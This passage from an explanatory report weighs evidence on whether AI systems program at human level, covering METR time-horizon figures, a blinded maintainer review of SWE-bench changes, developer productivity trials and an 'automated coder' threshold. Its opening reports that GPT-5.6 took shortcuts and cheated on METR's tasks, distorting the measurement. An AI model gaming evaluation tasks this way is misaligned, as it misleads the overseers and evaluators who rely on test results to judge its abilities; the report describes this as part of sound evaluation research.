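The first row follows METR's standard rule, which is also the right one for a human-level claim. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure is close to that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the figure may understate what GPT-5.6 can do, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had had no shortcut to take.

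Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so that measurement puts almost no upper limit on the estimate. The third figure would mean nearly seven working weeks, but it includes credit for work the model did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

METR did the test under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

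Newer measurements would help, but METR warns that it may test new models late or skip them, and it does not seem to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. A better result will require making the tasks longer and closing their loopholes. Running the present tasks on stronger models would mostly show that the models have reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

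METR's tasks and most coding benchmarks rely on automatic scoring. In a real project, a maintainer (the person responsible for the code) reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers' decisions differ from automatic scores.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs whose faulty tests OpenAI later documented. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections, without knowing which ones came from AI.

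The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had once been good enough to merge. Part of any rejection rate therefore comes from differences in reviewers' tastes. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

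Some rejections were for untidy code or not following a project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke something else or did not fix the original problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both values are rough because few of the tasks are long, but the gap between them is large.

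The study compared the models' first drafts, written without any reviewer comments, with human changes that had been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them. It therefore does not show that the models were worse than human programmers. A fair comparison would send first drafts from both to the same reviewer and let both respond to the comments.

The adjustment is also uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A model with a raw rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score between about 43% and 63%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It found an exception in one of the 27 problems it checked, but the later audit of the benchmark suggests that overly narrow tests were more common than that.

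The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study doesn't show whether maintainers would accept the work of late-2026 systems. It also provides little evidence about large changes, because the human changes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR review of 18 harder tasks. Its lasting result is that a claim of human-level performance at repairing code needs blinded reviewers as well as tests, and that human changes have to go through the same review.

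### Programmers who work with AI

METR ran a trial of early-2025 AI tools in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had saved them time. METR thinks this slowdown is slightly less surprising because code can pass tests and still fail review, and somebody has to do the extra work to make it acceptable to the project.

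That trial is out of date, and METR found it hard to repeat. In the follow-up, many developers avoided tasks they might have had to do without AI. The tasks that remained were probably those where AI helped least, which would make the tools look less useful than they were. METR thought AI was by then more likely to be speeding developers up, but considered the new data too unreliable to say by how much.

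AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. If writing code were the main thing holding projects back, releases should have risen much more. Developers still have to decide what to build, review the changes and make the parts work together. Some of the extra code may also have gone into projects that few people wanted.

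These studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show whether an AI system matches a programmer. An assistant can save its user time on dull work even if it is a much worse programmer, and an excellent one can waste time if the user checks every line. Measurements of how often AI completes tasks without help are more relevant. In September 2026 OpenAI published measurements of agents doing its own research work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. METR's horizon counts only unaided successes, so a developer comparing the two must first exclude the tasks that needed intervention from OpenAI's successes.

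The data-science competition that Luo and colleagues ran shows how hard it is to compare performance on long tasks. Teams had ten days in total and up to 100 submissions per challenge, while the autonomous AI tools had ten minutes per challenge. Two of the tools, MorphMind and Claude Code, would still have placed 9th and 10th among the 29 teams, but this ranking doesn't measure how well they would have done with ten days.

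### Replacing the workforce

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a far more demanding threshold than any of these tests. Its "automated coder" is a system that could replace all the coding staff at a leading AI company.

This threshold has three advantages. Nobody has to list the activities in advance, because a company that tries to manage without programmers will soon discover whatever a list would have left out. Memorised answers are of little use for work that nobody has done before. A system that writes correct but unmaintainable code would eventually fail, even if its first month looked successful.

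But it is a poor definition of human-level programming. Suppose a company has 100 programmers and an AI system can do 95% of their work better than they can. The company still needs people for the other 5%, so the system is not an automated coder, although it may be a better programmer than any single employee. The threshold compares the system with the staff's combined abilities, much as a pooled human score does. Cost matters too, since a company won't replace programmers with an equally good system that costs ten times as much.

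The threshold is also hard to apply in advance. A company may keep its programmers because it fears an accident or needs somebody to take responsibility, even if the system could do their work. It may also dismiss them too early and regret it. Outsiders would see only the staffing decision, and the company selling the system would have a reason to present any dismissals as proof that the system had met the threshold.

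A test between a contest and a dismissal would be more useful for the claim. Testers could draw 40 two-week jobs at random from private projects and give each to three developers and to the AI system, with the same access to the customer. Blinded maintainers would review the results and send comments back to both sides. At $100 an hour, the developers would cost

40 × 3 × 80 × $100 = $960,000

If results vary as much from job to job as in the earlier mathematics example, a test with 40 jobs would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It could detect a large gap but could not confirm that performance was nearly equal. After six months, the testers could count the faults each version had caused, which no present benchmark measures.

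### The verdict on programming

The evidence supports a stronger claim for contest programming than for any part of mathematics, because AI systems have beaten the best human competitors on the same tests. It doesn't support such a claim for other programming work. The maintainers' study covers only models from 2024 and 2025, so the newest systems may well match ordinary professionals at well-specified repairs, but no one has yet run that comparison.

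| Activity | Best evidence by December 2026 | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | First place in both AtCoder divisions, and full marks on three years of IOI problems | Published computing costs | Above the best people |
| Repairing existing code | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes from 2024–2025 models | Current models, and human first drafts under the same review | Not established |
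| Well-specified tasks of several hours | A 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | Human success rates, and a reliable measurement of newer models | Not established |
| Engineering over days or weeks | Company measurements and studies of people who use AI | Professionals and AI on the same private projects | Not established |
| Deciding what to build | No systematic test | An agreed way to measure it | Unknown |
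| **Programming as a whole** | **Superhuman results in contests** | **A human baseline for ordinary professional work** | **Not established** |
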